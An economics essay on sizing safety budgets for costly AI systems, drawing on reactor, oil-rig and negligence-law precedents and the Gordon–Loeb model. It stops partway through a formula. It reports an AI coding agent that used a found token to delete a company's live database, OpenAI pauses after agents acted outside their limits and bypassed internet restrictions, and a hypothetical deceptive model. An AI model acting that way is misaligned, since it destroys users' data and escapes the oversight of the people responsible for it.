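# Valuing safety spending on costly AI systems: replacement cost, expected loss and the value of life

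## What an AI accident costs, and who bears the cost

In a cost-benefit analysis, an analyst estimates a project's costs and gains in money and subtracts the costs from the gains to decide whether the project is worth its price. In safety work, the cost is the price of a safeguard, which is anything a firm buys to make accidents less likely or less severe, and the gain is the harm the safeguard prevents. Owners and regulators of reactors, aircraft and rockets justify safety spending this way. Developers of frontier AI systems, the most capable current AI models and the machines that run them, now spend enough on those systems to warrant the same analysis.

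Anyone who sets a safety budget has to decide whom they are acting for and which harms they want to avoid, because both affect how much they should spend. A manager who acts only for shareholders counts fewer harms than a regulator who acts for the public, and so has reason to stop spending sooner.

Analysts can put a figure on the harm in three ways. Replacement cost is what the owner would have to pay to restore a lost asset, or the service it gave, to its former state. Expected loss is the average harm from a year of operation, calculated by multiplying the probability of each possible accident by the loss it would cause and adding the results. The value of a statistical life (VSL) is the total that many people would pay for small cuts in risk that together prevent one expected death. Analysts use it to put a monetary value on each death that a safeguard would prevent.

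AI accidents vary widely in size. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, a paper for the research institute RAND, collects news reports of AI agents (systems that take actions on their own) that wiped companies' code, leaked sensitive information or hacked other agents inside a firm. He also cites scenarios, based on analogies with cyber incidents and natural disasters, in which damage ranges from millions to billions of dollars. Jackson expects such accidents to continue because firms are adding unpredictable software to systems already too complex for anyone to foresee how failures will combine. He would therefore judge AI by its net benefit, the gains minus the costs of accidents, misuse and disruption. He is writing about competition between nations and between firms, but the same calculation applies to a developer's safety budget.

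### The marginal rule

Comparing a safety programme's total cost with its total gain shows whether the programme is better than none, but not how large it should be. A firm could spend $10, prevent $50 of expected loss and still have spent too much, if the tenth dollar prevented only 40 cents of that loss.

Under the marginal rule, a firm should increase safety spending until the last dollar prevents one dollar of expected loss. Each extra dollar prevents more than a dollar of expected loss before that point and less than a dollar after it. Let B(s) be the expected yearly loss that the firm prevents by spending s dollars a year. The net gain, B(s) − s, is largest where the slope of B equals 1.

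The rule depends on diminishing returns, which are plausible when a firm buys its cheapest and most effective safeguards first. It works less well for safeguards that can't be bought in useful parts. Half of a secure data center may protect nothing, so the first dollars look wasted even though the finished building would pay for itself several times over. The analyst then has to compare having the whole building with not having it. If even the best available safeguard prevents less harm than it costs, the firm should buy none under the rule.

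A firm that follows the rule will usually stop spending on safety while some risk remains, because removing more risk would cost more than the harm it would prevent, as the analyst has valued that harm. Most of the dispute about the rule is about how to value the harm.

The cost of a safeguard also includes income that the developer gives up. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) reports that Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, delayed training a powerful new model over security concerns. A delay like that can cost a developer sales even if the developer buys no new equipment, so an analyst who counted only the security team's invoices would underestimate the safeguard's cost.

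### Discounting

Safeguards often cost money now to prevent harm years from now. Discounting converts both to their value at a common date. At a discount rate r, a loss of X dollars t years from now has a present value of X / (1 + r)^t, the sum that would grow to X by then if it earned r a year. A loss of $1 billion ten years away has a present value of $744 million at a rate of 3% and $508 million at 7%. The choice of rate matters far more for a loss a century away, when the same $1 billion has a present value of $52 million at 3% and little more than $1 million at 7%. As EDGI's *Changes to EPA's COBRA Tool Have Major Implications for Climate Policy* points out, a higher rate makes it more likely that present costs outweigh future benefits.

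US federal agencies take their discount rates from Circular A-4, the Office of Management and Budget's (OMB) guide to cost-benefit analysis. The 2003 edition requires agencies to show results at both 3% and 7%, according to OMB's *Accounting Methods under EO 14192*, a guidance note on an executive order about deregulation. OMB replaced that edition in 2023 and reinstated it in February 2025, according to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*. EDGI gives 2% as the rate in the 2023 edition, and at that rate the loss a century away would count as $138 million.

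Discounting also lets an analyst compare a single purchase with a yearly cost. In OMB's example, $200 million in a savings account at 7% yields $14 million a year forever. A developer that pays $200 million once for a safeguard that never wears out therefore bears the equivalent of $14 million a year. Security equipment wears out, so its yearly cost is higher.

### Owner's loss and third-party loss

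Owner's loss is the cost of an accident to the firm that owns the system, before any legal claims. It includes the repair bill and the income lost during repairs. Third-party loss is the cost to other people and firms, such as a customer whose records are deleted or an injured bystander who has never used the product.

The words "before any legal claims" prevent double counting. If an accident does $1 million of damage to a customer and a court orders the developer to pay $1 million, the total harm is still $1 million, because the award only changes who bears it. An analyst working for the public therefore counts the damage once and leaves out the award, while an analyst working for the developer counts only what the developer expects to pay.

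Jackson notes that part of a population may enjoy the benefits of AI while others bear the losses, though he leaves this out of his scenarios to keep them simple. A country can have a positive net benefit even if some of its people lose heavily and gain nothing.

Company law does not always settle on whose behalf a developer should spend. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a form of company whose directors have duties beyond profit. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its first sale of shares to the public, describes a duty to balance its stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct materially affects, and its stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. This duty does not set a safety budget, so whoever applies the marginal rule has to choose how much weight to give each dollar of third-party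 loss. A firm that gives those losses no weight stops spending when its last dollar saves the firm itself one dollar. If it counts them in full, it continues until the last dollar saves one dollar for everyone together, which can mean a much larger budget.

Anthropic tells investors that the third-party share of the cost could be very large. National Law Review's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question* quotes its warning that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident. But companies commonly disclose long lists of dangers before going public, as Jay Ritter, an expert on share offerings at the University of Florida, notes in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. The warning is evidence that Anthropic thinks such a loss is possible, though Anthropic gives no probability or amount.

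### What a developer pays for

Computing power, or compute, is the largest expense. It includes chips, the data centers that house them, and electricity. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, against revenue of $16.3 billion, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* (2026). Yet the company owned little of the hardware. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) puts its capital spending in the same period at $482 million and reports that chips and other equipment make up about 80% of a data center's cost. If a developer rents, a data center fire would mostly destroy other firms' property, and the hardware would count as third-party loss. Anthropic has begun to buy chips in some cases, and it bears that risk itself for the chips it owns.

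A developer that rents computing capacity may still have to pay for it after an accident. Tully counts $630 billion of compute contracts in the prospectus. Of these, 70% by value are non-cancellable, so Anthropic must pay for that capacity whether or not it uses it. If an accident forced a developer with such contracts to withdraw its model while the data centers still worked, it would lose its income but still owe most of its compute bill.

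A training run is the long computation in which a model learns from data. The final run, which produces the released model, is a small part of the cost of research. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, of which about $500 million went to final runs. The rest went to experiments, generating training data and other research. They put the share of final runs at 23% for MiniMax and 12% for Z.ai, two smaller Chinese developers. The sample is small and the error ranges are wide, but final runs account for a minority of the spending at all three companies.

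Training produces the model weights, the numbers that make up the model. They are stored in files that anyone with access can copy. CBS News reports that Anthropic warns investors about intruders, including state-backed hackers and its own insiders, who might gain access to its models. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, urge governments to strengthen security around weights. A thief who copies the files leaves the originals in place, so the owner can keep running its service as before.

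Staff are the other large expense. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) put researchers and engineers, including their shares in the company, at 29–49% of the cost of developing the models it examined, with hardware at 47–64% and energy at 2–6%. More recent figures for a whole company look similar. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimates that Anthropic's expenses in 2025 were $9.7 billion: $4.1 billion for research compute, $2.7 billion for running models for customers, and $2.9 billion for staff and everything else. Epoch AI calls these numbers somewhat speculative because they rest on press reports. The two compute items total $6.8 billion, fairly close to the $7.3 billion that the Wall Street Journal reported from a draft of Anthropic's prospectus, as quoted by thezvi in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. Employees will survive most accidents, but the months they spend on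 investigation and repair are a cost too.

When an accident interrupts a service, the developer loses the income from selling it. Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho (2026), in *Can AI companies become profitable?*, estimate that OpenAI took in about $6 billion during the four months of 2025 when GPT-5 was its leading model, and paid about $4 billion for the compute to serve users. An interruption for those four months would have cost OpenAI about $2 billion if the compute bill had stopped with the service, and about $6 billion if the bill had continued. They compare frontier models to infrastructure that loses value fast, because a rival or a successor overtakes each one within months. A long outage can therefore take up most of the time a model has to earn money.

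### The running example

The later calculations all use one developer, and every figure for it is invented. It faces a 2% chance of a major accident each year, and the accident would have four consequences.

| Consequence | Size | Kind of loss |
|---|---|---|
| Restoring the system | $0.5 billion | Owner's loss |
| Income the developer misses | $4 billion | Owner's loss |
| Damage to other people and firms | $10 billion | Third-party loss |
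| Deaths | 500 people | Third-party loss |

The $10 billion does not include a value for the deaths, which must be estimated by a separate method. The $4 billion of missed income is already discounted to the year of the accident.

The dollar figures for the owner are plausible. Anthropic's revenue from April to June 2026 was $11.6 billion, according to Hindustan Times, so $4 billion is roughly one month's revenue. Denain and Wu think OpenAI paid about $0.5 billion for its final training runs in 2024. No comparable figures support the 2% chance, the harm to others or the number of deaths.

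Each $100 million a year that the developer spends on safeguards halves the remaining chance of an accident. To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume that safeguards don't change how much damage an accident does.

The first $100 million a year cuts the chance of an accident from 2% to 1%. Across 100 such developers, that would mean an average of one accident a year instead of two.

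## Replacement cost for reactors, rigs and AI systems

Replacement cost is the simplest of the three methods because an owner can often get most of the figure from suppliers' prices and does not have to put a value on human life.

Replacement cost is easy to confuse with other sums. Suppose a firm paid $100 million for computer chips two years ago, and a fire destroys them. Chip prices have since fallen, so the firm can buy the same computing power for $40 million. The new chips take six months to arrive, and renting similar machines until then costs $15 million. The day before the fire, a dealer would have paid $30 million for the old chips.

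The fire costs the firm $55 million. Of this, $40 million is the replacement cost of the chips and $15 million is the cost of replacing their service during the wait. The total excludes the original $100 million because it is a sunk cost, meaning money that the firm has already spent and cannot recover. The dealer's $30 million is the market value of the chips, which matters only if the firm was about to sell them.

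Replacement cost can overstate a loss because an owner does not have to replace what it loses. If the old chips would have earned only $35 million more before they became obsolete, the firm would do better to leave the hall empty and lose that $35 million than to spend $55 million restoring them. The loss is the smaller of the cost of restoring the service and the value of having it.

### How the NRC values a lost reactor

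Owners seldom rebuild a reactor after its core has melted. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, therefore looks at what it costs to replace the electricity. NRC's *Replacement Energy Costs*, an appendix to its guidance on cost-benefit analysis, gives this formula:

V = N × ΔF × U

V is the present value of the costs that a safety measure averts, and N is the number of reactors it affects. ΔF is how much the measure reduces each reactor's yearly chance of a severe accident. U is the "integrated value" of a lost reactor, and calculating it takes most of the work.

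The NRC's example is a reactor in PJM, a wholesale electricity market in the eastern United States, with a licence that lasts until 2045. When the reactor stops, a more expensive power station takes over, and the market price rises for every buyer in the region. Some reactors affect the price more than others, so the NRC considers a high-cost case and a low-cost case. In the high-cost case, the price rises by $0.74 per megawatt-hour in 2023, the first year of the calculation. PJM expected to generate about 788 million megawatt-hours that year, so buyers would pay an extra $583 million.

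A reactor lost in 2023 would also be missing in every later year, so the NRC repeats the calculation for each year to 2045, allows for growth in demand, and discounts the results at 7%. The total is $9.98 billion in the costly case and $1.65 billion in the cheap one.

A later accident would leave fewer years of electricity to replace. In the costly case, losing the reactor in 2030 would cost $5.99 billion and losing it in 2045 would cost $221 million. The NRC adds the costs for all 23 possible accident years to get U, which is $100.8 billion in the costly case and $15.2 billion in the cheap case, with a midpoint of $58 billion. U is larger than the cost of any single accident because it covers every year in which the reactor could fail. The NRC then multiplies U by the chance of an accident per year.

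A measure that cut the chance of an accident by one in a million per reactor-year would therefore be worth about $58,000, with a range of $15,200 to $100,800. This is the total benefit over the remaining 23 years, or about $2,500 a year on average. The appendix includes an instruction to divide U by the number of years remaining, but its worked example skips that step. Skipping it is correct if the aim is to value the measure over all 23 years.

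The $58,000 is a loss to people who buy electricity. The calculation applies the price rise to all the electricity in the region, and a single reactor makes only a small part of it. Most of the extra money goes to the owners of other power stations, who sell the same electricity as before at a higher price. An analyst working for the whole public would subtract the other owners' gain, while one working for the reactor's owner would need the owner's lost income, which the formula leaves out.

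The main guidance, *Regulatory Analysis Guidelines of the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (NRC), adds the cost of cleanup to the cost of replacement power. Its example is a hypothetical 910-megawatt reactor with 24 years left to run. It multiplies the cut in the yearly chance of a severe accident by $10 billion for replacement power and $13 billion for cleanup, in 1993 dollars. A rule that cut that chance by one in a million at each of 100 such reactors would avert $2.3 million of these costs, or $23,000 per reactor. The calculation leaves out the original price of building the reactor because that is a sunk cost. The NRC values harm to health and damage to property outside the plant separately, using a set sum per unit of radiation dose for health.

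### The cost of shutting down for safety

Some safety measures require the owner to stop the reactor while engineers install them. The NRC counts the replacement electricity for that period as a cost of the measure. In its example, one extra day of shutdown in April 2023 costs between $160,888 and $737,405.

A day of shutdown costs about seven times as much as the NRC's formula allows for a one-in-a-million cut in risk in the costly case, and about eleven times as much in the cheap case. If replacement electricity were the only thing at stake, a measure that adds a day to a shutdown would have to cut the yearly chance of an accident by 7 to 11 in a million to pay for that day. The cleanup and harm to health that the measure averts would also count in its favour.

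The price rise on the day of the shutdown is more than four times as large in the costly case as in the cheap one, yet the reduction in risk needed to justify the day's cost is similar in both. This is because a reactor whose electricity is expensive to replace is expensive both to lose and to stop. The same is true of costly AI systems, as OpenAI's training pauses in 2026 illustrate.

### Three Mile Island

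On March 28, 1979, part of the core melted in unit 2 of the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, and the reactor never ran again. It had cost $700 million to build and had been in service for 90 days, according to *Three Mile Island-2*, a page by the local campaign group Three Mile Island Alert.

Cleaning up the reactor cost more than building it. The cleanup ended in 1993 at an announced cost of about $975 million, according to the NRC, which adds that later work on dismantling and waste will raise the total. The owner, General Public Utilities (GPU), had only $300 million of insurance on the unit, according to GAO (1980), a report by Congress's audit agency, the General Accounting Office.

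GPU also had to buy electricity. It had expected to pay about 0.4 cents per kilowatt-hour for fuel at Three Mile Island, while coal cost about 1.2 cents and oil about 4.8 cents. GAO estimated the extra cost of power at $295 million for the first year and expected about $325 million in 1980. At that rate, total spending on replacement power would equal the construction cost of unit 2 after a little over two years.

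Much of this expense came from a reactor the accident had not damaged. Unit 1 was shut for refuelling on the day of the accident, and the NRC did not let it restart until October 1985, six and a half years later. The NRC also ordered other reactors of the same design to close but soon let them reopen. The cost of an accident can depend heavily on what regulators do with undamaged machines. The NRC notes that the three surviving units at Chernobyl kept running because the country was short of energy, while all six units at Fukushima Dai-ichi closed for good, including two undamaged ones.

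State regulators worsened GPU's position by removing both Three Mile Island units from its rate base, the set of assets on which a utility may earn a return. Two of GPU's three operating companies could no longer meet the legal requirements for selling long-term bonds. More than two years after the accident, GAO's *Greater Commitment Needed to Solve Continuing Problems at Three Mile Island* described GPU as "on the brink of insolvency", with $600 million of cleanup costs still unfunded.

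Insurers paid about $71 million in outsiders' claims and legal costs, according to the NRC, which is less than a tenth of the cleanup bill. That figure leaves out some of what other people lost. By September 1981 GPU's customers had paid $202 million more for electricity than they would have without the accident, according to GAO's *Financial and Operational Problems at Three Mile Island* (1981), and federal agencies expected to have spent about $275 million by the end of that year. Residents and plant workers suffered mental distress, which the NRC considers the main effect on health. The plant's owner still lost enough to have a strong financial reason to prevent another accident.

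The loss was also large enough to raise doubts about whether an owner could cover it. The NRC now requires at least $1.06 billion of insurance at each reactor site to pay for stabilising and decontaminating a damaged reactor.

### Deepwater Horizon

On April 20, 2010, gas and oil burst out of a well that the Deepwater Horizon rig was drilling for BP in the Gulf of Mexico. The resulting explosion and fire killed 11 people on the rig, which sank two days later. The well leaked oil for almost three months.

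BP rented the rig from its owner, the drilling company Transocean, much as many AI developers rent their data centers. Transocean had insured the rig for $560 million, which was more than its value in the company's accounts, so it recorded a gain of about $270 million on the rig when the insurers paid.

By 2018, BP had recorded about $65 billion in costs from the disaster in its accounts. The rig's insured value is less than 1% of that. The total includes penalties as well as cleanup and compensation, so it is only a rough guide to the harm. Even if the harm were half that amount, the rig's insured value would be less than 2% of it.

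An analyst who used replacement cost here would have recommended far too little spending. A safeguard that removes a one-in-a-thousand yearly chance of such a blowout would be worth $560,000 a year if the rig were the only loss, and $65 million a year if the analyst counted everything BP paid. At any yearly price between those figures, the safeguard would be worth buying, but an analyst who counted only the rig would reject it.

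### When replacement cost supports spending

An owner has a strong reason to spend on safety when an accident would destroy its asset, a replacement would take a long time to get, and the owner would have to pay for the loss. GPU was mostly in this position. Its reactor was wrecked, and it had to buy expensive electricity for years.

An owner that keeps a spare has much less at stake, because the spare limits both the repair bill and the lost income. An insured owner also saves little by preventing a loss, unless the insurer charges careful customers less. A utility can pass its costs on to customers. By March 1980, GPU had charged customers $97 million of the first year's $295 million in extra power costs and deferred the rest to recover later. A firm that expects to recover more of its costs this way will spend less to avoid an accident.

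An owner who cares only about protecting an asset can still make the public safer. The cooling system that keeps a reactor from melting also keeps radioactive material away from the neighbours. GPU would have wanted better cooling to save its investment, and that cooling would have made everyone nearby safer. This works only if the same event harms both the asset and the neighbours. If a machine can hurt other people while working normally, protecting the investment gives its owner no reason to prevent that harm.

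### Hardware

Hardware is the most expensive part of an AI system. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, told investors in August 2025 that a data center drawing one gigawatt, about the output of a large reactor, costs $50–60 billion. A buyer may wait months for new chips.

A data center destroyed by a fire or an attack therefore meets the first two conditions, but it meets the third only for its owner. If the developer rents the data center, the landlord has more reason than the developer to install sprinklers, while the developer worries about having nowhere to run its models.

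The high price of the hardware is a poor guide to how much to spend on the safety of the model. A developer that justified its whole safety budget by the value of its data centers would have reason to buy fire doors, which protect the chips, but no reason to test whether its models would help someone build a weapon, because the chips would survive that misuse.

### Weights

Model weights are expensive to produce, but storing a copy costs little. A model with a trillion parameters, the individual numbers in its weights, takes up about 2 terabytes at two bytes each. Cloud storage costs around two cents per gigabyte a month, so a spare copy would cost about $40 a month. If a fault wipes the working copy, the developer can load the spare, and the replacement cost is a few hours of staff time and some lost sales.

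If every copy disappeared, the developer would have to train the model again. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent about $500 million on all its final training runs in 2024 combined. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* found that the cost of the largest runs had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016, and projected that it would pass $1 billion by 2027. But replacing a model should cost much less than developing it did. OpenAI spent about ten times as much on research computing as on final runs, and it would not have to repeat most of the experiments, because its staff would remember what they had learned. A model of a given ability also becomes cheaper to train each year as chips and training methods improve.

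A backup doesn't help if the model itself is faulty. Suppose a developer discovers that its model deceives users in some rare situation. Every copy has the same flaw, so the developer has to correct the model or train a new one, which may require new research. Meanwhile, it may have to withdraw the model and lose the income. Of the ways to lose a model, this is the most likely to cost the developer a large sum while its machines and files remain intact.

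Theft is harder to fit into the method. The developer loses exclusive use of the system and can't buy it back, because nobody can prove that a thief has deleted the last copy. Yet the replacement cost appears to be zero, because the developer has nothing to restore.

An analyst can still estimate the owner's loss from the sales lost to a stolen copy. Suppose a rival with a stolen copy of GPT-5 had taken a tenth of OpenAI's customers during the model's four months in the lead. On Sevilla and colleagues' figures, OpenAI would have lost $600 million in revenue but saved $400 million in computing costs, for a net loss of $200 million. The loss would have stopped growing once OpenAI released a better model. Harm to other people could continue after that, because a thief can remove the model's protections against misuse and keep using it.

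Each extra backup makes the developer less likely to lose the model by accident, but it also gives thieves another copy to target. Since one or two well-kept copies already make accidental loss very unlikely, a developer worried about theft should keep few copies and guard them closely.

### An agent that deleted a customer's database

In April 2026 an AI agent deleted the main database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms. *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026) reports the account of the company's founder, Jeremy Crane. The agent was part of the coding tool Cursor and used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 model. It was working on a routine task in a test environment when its login details failed to match. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume that held PocketOS's live data, which took about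 nine seconds.

The agent could do this because it found an access token, a kind of password for software, on the user's machine. The token gave it full control of the company's account with Railway, which hosted the database. According to Railway's account of the incident, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, customers had 48 hours to undo a deletion made through Railway's website, but the older route the agent used deleted data at once. The deletion also made the backups appear to be gone.

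Crane at first believed he had lost three months of reservations. But Railway had kept disaster backups at another site, and it restored the data within 30 minutes once its chief executive was in touch with Crane. The disruption lasted about 30 hours. Some later accounts make the loss sound permanent. Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (2026), for example, says the backups were lost and does not mention the recovery.

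The replacement cost of the AI system was zero. The model's weights were unchanged, the machines it ran on were undamaged, and Anthropic and Cursor could go on selling their products. Railway took about half an hour to restore the database because a copy existed. Without that copy, PocketOS could have gone out of business. Most of the loss was 30 hours of disruption for PocketOS and the rental firms that depended on it.

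In this accident, the firm that could most easily have prevented the harm did not own the AI system. That firm, Railway, changed its software so that customers could undo any deletion for 48 hours, however it was made. The safeguard was probably cheap, and it also protects customers from human mistakes. Someone who began with the value of the AI model would not have thought of it.

PocketOS might have had trouble recovering a larger loss from an insurer. According to an opinion piece in Infosecurity Magazine, cyber insurance policies are usually written for losses caused by an intruder. If a company's own agent deletes records with a valid password, the insurer may argue that the policy does not apply.

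### The running example

The invented developer's first $100 million a year of safeguards cuts the yearly chance of an accident by one percentage point. If the developer counts only the $0.5 billion cost of restoring its system, the safeguards save it 1% of that on average, or $5 million a year, which is $1 for every $20 it spends.

Adding the $4 billion of missed income raises the owner's loss to $4.5 billion and the yearly saving to $45 million. This is nine times the saving calculated from the cost of the system alone, so that cost by itself can badly understate the owner's interest in safety. But $45 million is still less than half of what the safeguards cost. A manager acting only for the shareholders would not buy them unless an accident would cost the developer at least $10 billion.

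A developer with good backups might gain even less from preventing the accident. If it could restore the system for almost nothing, the saving would fall from $45 million to about $40 million. The backups would make the developer safer but slightly weaken its financial case for prevention.

### What it costs to pause

OpenAI paused some of its work twice in the summer and autumn of 2026, after its agents acted outside their limits. Axios reported a two-week pause in the training that prepares OpenAI's latest models for release (*OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, August 2026). OpenAI said its largest planned training run stayed on hold until August 28 (*Path to Astra*, September 2026). Press Trust of India reported that a broader pause in September also covered testing the most capable models and running them with tools (*OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent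 bypasses internet curbs*, September 2026).

These pauses resemble the NRC's extra day of shutdown because expensive equipment was unavailable for its planned use, even though nothing was broken. A one-gigawatt data center priced at $55 billion, the middle of Huang's range, gives a rough idea of the cost. If equipment makes up 80% of the price, as Tully reports, and lasts five years, it loses about $24 million of its value each day. Leaving all of it idle for two weeks would waste about $340 million.

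A pause in training may cost much less than this, because the developer can use the chips for something else, such as serving more customers or running smaller experiments. The cost is then the value of the planned work minus the value of the substitute. The September pause left OpenAI with fewer substitutes because it ruled out more kinds of work.

Delay also costs money if competitors keep going. GPT-5 earned about $2 billion more than its computing cost during its four months as OpenAI's leading model. If a two-week delay had shortened that period by two weeks, OpenAI would have lost roughly $230 million. If every competitor had paused too, OpenAI would have lost much less, because GPT-5 would still have been its leading model for four months, only slightly later.

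Owners of costly machines have more reason to buy safeguards with a fixed price. A $1 million fire system is a better purchase for a $50 billion data center than for a $50 million one. A pause is different because its cost rises with the value of the machines. Equipment that lasts five years loses about 0.8% of its value in two weeks. If the only aim is to protect the equipment, a two-week pause is worthwhile when it lowers the chance of losing all of it by at least 0.8 percentage points, whether the data center is cheap or expensive.

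The result is worse when the accident would leave the machines intact, as most AI accidents would. More expensive machines then make a pause more costly without adding to the harm it prevents, so even a developer that counts harm to others can be slower to stop. Suppose the invented developer could cut its chance of an accident from 2% to 1% by leaving a one-gigawatt data center idle. Its own expected losses would fall by $45 million, which would pay for less than two days. Counting the $10 billion of damage to other people and firms would add $100 million, enough for about four more days. If the data center had cost five times as much, the combined savings would pay for little more than one day.

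Earlier accidents give some evidence of this pressure. While unit 1 at Three Mile Island stood idle, New Jersey's utility regulator repeatedly told the NRC how much the delay was costing and asked it to allow a restart once the reactor had met all safety requirements. According to GAO, GPU's managers thought the NRC was taking longer than necessary. GAO itself urged the NRC to decide quickly. By the time of the Deepwater Horizon blowout, the rig was 43 days late for its next job. Members of Congress who investigated the accident calculated that the delay might have cost BP $21 million in hire fees. These cases show that people track delays closely when a machine is expensive, but they don't prove that anyone took a particular shortcut to save money.

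OpenAI's pauses are evidence on the other side, because the company stopped work on some of its most valuable projects. But both pauses came after something had gone wrong. It is less clear whether a developer would stop equally valuable work because of a warning alone, and the incentive to wait for more evidence grows with the price of the machines.

Owners can reduce this pressure by making it cheaper to stop. In the NRC's costly case, replacement electricity adds $0.55 per megawatt-hour to prices in spring, compared with an average of $0.74 over the year, so a utility can save money by scheduling safety work then. AI developers can schedule safety tests between training runs. They can also save the partly trained weights at regular intervals, so a paused run can resume from the last copy and the developer loses time but very little computation.

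## Expected loss and how much to spend

A safety budget depends on how likely a loss is as well as what the lost asset would cost to replace. An accident that does $1 billion of damage once in ten years justifies far more spending than one that does the same damage once in a thousand years.

### Expected loss

The invented developer faces only one kind of accident, so its expected loss is the probability of that accident times its cost. For the owner, a 2% yearly chance of losing $4.5 billion comes to $90 million a year. The accident would also do $10 billion of damage to other people and firms and kill 500 people. At $10 million per death, a round figure near those that US regulators use, the deaths add $5 billion and bring the total to $19.5 billion. At the same 2% chance, the expected loss to everyone is $390 million a year.

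Adding up the expected losses from several possible accidents can overstate the total if a second accident would do no further damage. Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, give the example of two attacks with an 80% and a 90% chance of being attempted, each of which succeeds one time in ten. The two chances of a successful attack add up to 17%, but the chance that at least one succeeds is 16.28%. The expected loss should be based on the lower figure if the first breach does all the damage. The difference is negligible for rare accidents.

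Computer security managers often use annualized loss expectancy (ALE), which is the loss from one incident multiplied by the average number of incidents a year. In the university lecture notes *Security Metrics, Security Investment Models and Intro to R*, Moore suggests framing security decisions in the language of business, and a yearly dollar figure is easy to compare with other costs. A company whose AI agent deletes customer files 12 times a year, at $50,000 a time, has an ALE of $600,000. A company with a one-in-ten-thousand yearly chance of a $6 billion accident has the same ALE. The first company can pay for its losses out of its ordinary budget, while an accident might bankrupt the second, and the ALE alone doesn't show this difference.

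*Quantifiable & Comparable Evaluations of Cyber Defensive Capabilities* (2019), a survey of ways to evaluate cyber defences, describes return on security investment, which is the fall in ALE minus the cost of the safeguard, all divided by that cost. The invented developer's first $100 million a year of safeguards prevents $195 million of expected loss to everyone, a return of 95%, but only $45 million of that loss is the owner's, which gives the owner a return of −55%. This measure is a poor way to choose the size of a budget because, with diminishing returns, the highest return tends to come from a tiny budget that leaves out other safeguards worth having.

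### The Hand formula

American courts make a similar comparison when they decide whether someone was negligent (failed to take reasonable care). Judge Learned Hand expressed the comparison in algebra in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.*, a 1947 federal appeals court case.

In January 1944, a tug's crew adjusted the mooring lines of some barges in New York harbour. One barge, the Anna C, broke loose and hit a tanker, whose propeller tore a hole in the barge's hull. The Anna C sank with a cargo of US government flour. The bargee, the employee who looked after the barge, had gone ashore the day before. If he had been aboard, he could have called for help in time to keep it afloat.

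The court had to decide whether the barge's owner was partly to blame for leaving it unattended. Hand reasoned that the owner's duty depended on the probability that the barge would break away (P), the loss if it did (L), and the burden of adequate precautions (B). An owner who omits a precaution is negligent if

B < P × L

The court held that the owner should have had someone aboard during daylight working hours, and it reduced the owner's compensation.

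Taken literally, the formula can justify too much spending. P × L is the whole expected loss, but few precautions remove all of it, so B should be compared with the part that the precaution removes. The marginal rule applies here too, as everyone's losses in the running example show:

| Yearly spending | Yearly chance of an accident | Expected loss | Loss prevented by the latest $100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
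| $0 | 2% | $390 million | – |
| $100 million | 1% | $195 million | $195 million |
| $200 million | 0.5% | $97.5 million | $97.5 million |
| $300 million | 0.25% | $48.8 million | $48.8 million |

A $300 million programme passes Hand's test because it costs less than the $390 million expected loss. It also passes a stricter test, because it prevents $341 million of loss, which is more than it costs. But the third $100 million prevents less than $49 million of loss, so the developer would do better to spend only $200 million.

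Courts often apply the formula at the margin without saying so, because the injured party usually names one precaution that the defendant failed to take. Hand required the bargee to be aboard only during working hours, when crews were constantly moving barges in the crowded wartime harbour.

### The Gordon–Loeb model

Gordon and Loeb, two researchers at the University of Maryland, extended this reasoning from single precautions to a firm's whole security budget. They had in mind a firm protecting information such as a customer list, but they note that the model can also shed light on protecting other assets. It starts from three quantities:

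- t, the probability that someone attempts an attack
- v, the vulnerability, which is the probability that an attempt succeeds if the firm spends nothing more on security
- λ, the money the firm loses if an attempt succeeds

The expected loss without extra security is t × v × λ. *Investing in Cybersecurity*, a later account of the model, combines t and v into a single probability of a breach, so an analyst can use the hypothetical developer's 2% as that probability.

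The breach-probability function p(s, v) gives the chance that an attempt succeeds after the firm has spent s dollars on extra security. Gordon and Loeb make three assumptions about it. First, an asset that nobody can breach stays safe whatever the firm spends. Second, a firm that spends nothing keeps its original vulnerability v, so p(0, v) = v. Third, each extra dollar lowers the chance of a breach by less than the dollar before, and enough spending brings that chance arbitrarily close to zero but never to zero.

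In this notation, the net benefit of spending s dollars is

N(s) = [v − p(s, v)] × tλ − s

If any spending is worthwhile, the best amount, s*, satisfies the first-order condition

−p′(s*, v) × tλ = 1

Here p′ is the slope of p as spending rises. The condition is the marginal rule written for a breach-probability function.

The best budget is always smaller than the expected loss, because no budget can prevent more than the whole of it. Gordon and Loeb found a much lower ceiling for two families of breach-probability function. The first is

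p(s, v) = v / (αs + 1)^β

where α and β measure how much protection a dollar buys, and β is at least 1. When β is 1, the best budget is never more than 25% of the expected loss. The ceiling rises with β towards 1/e, or about 37%, where e is the number 2.718 on which natural logarithms are based. Suppose α is 0.00001 and tλ is $400,000. A firm whose vulnerability is 1 has an expected loss of $400,000 and should spend $100,000, exactly 25%. At half that vulnerability it should spend about $41,400, or 21% of its expected loss.

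The second family is

p(s, v) = v^(αs + 1)

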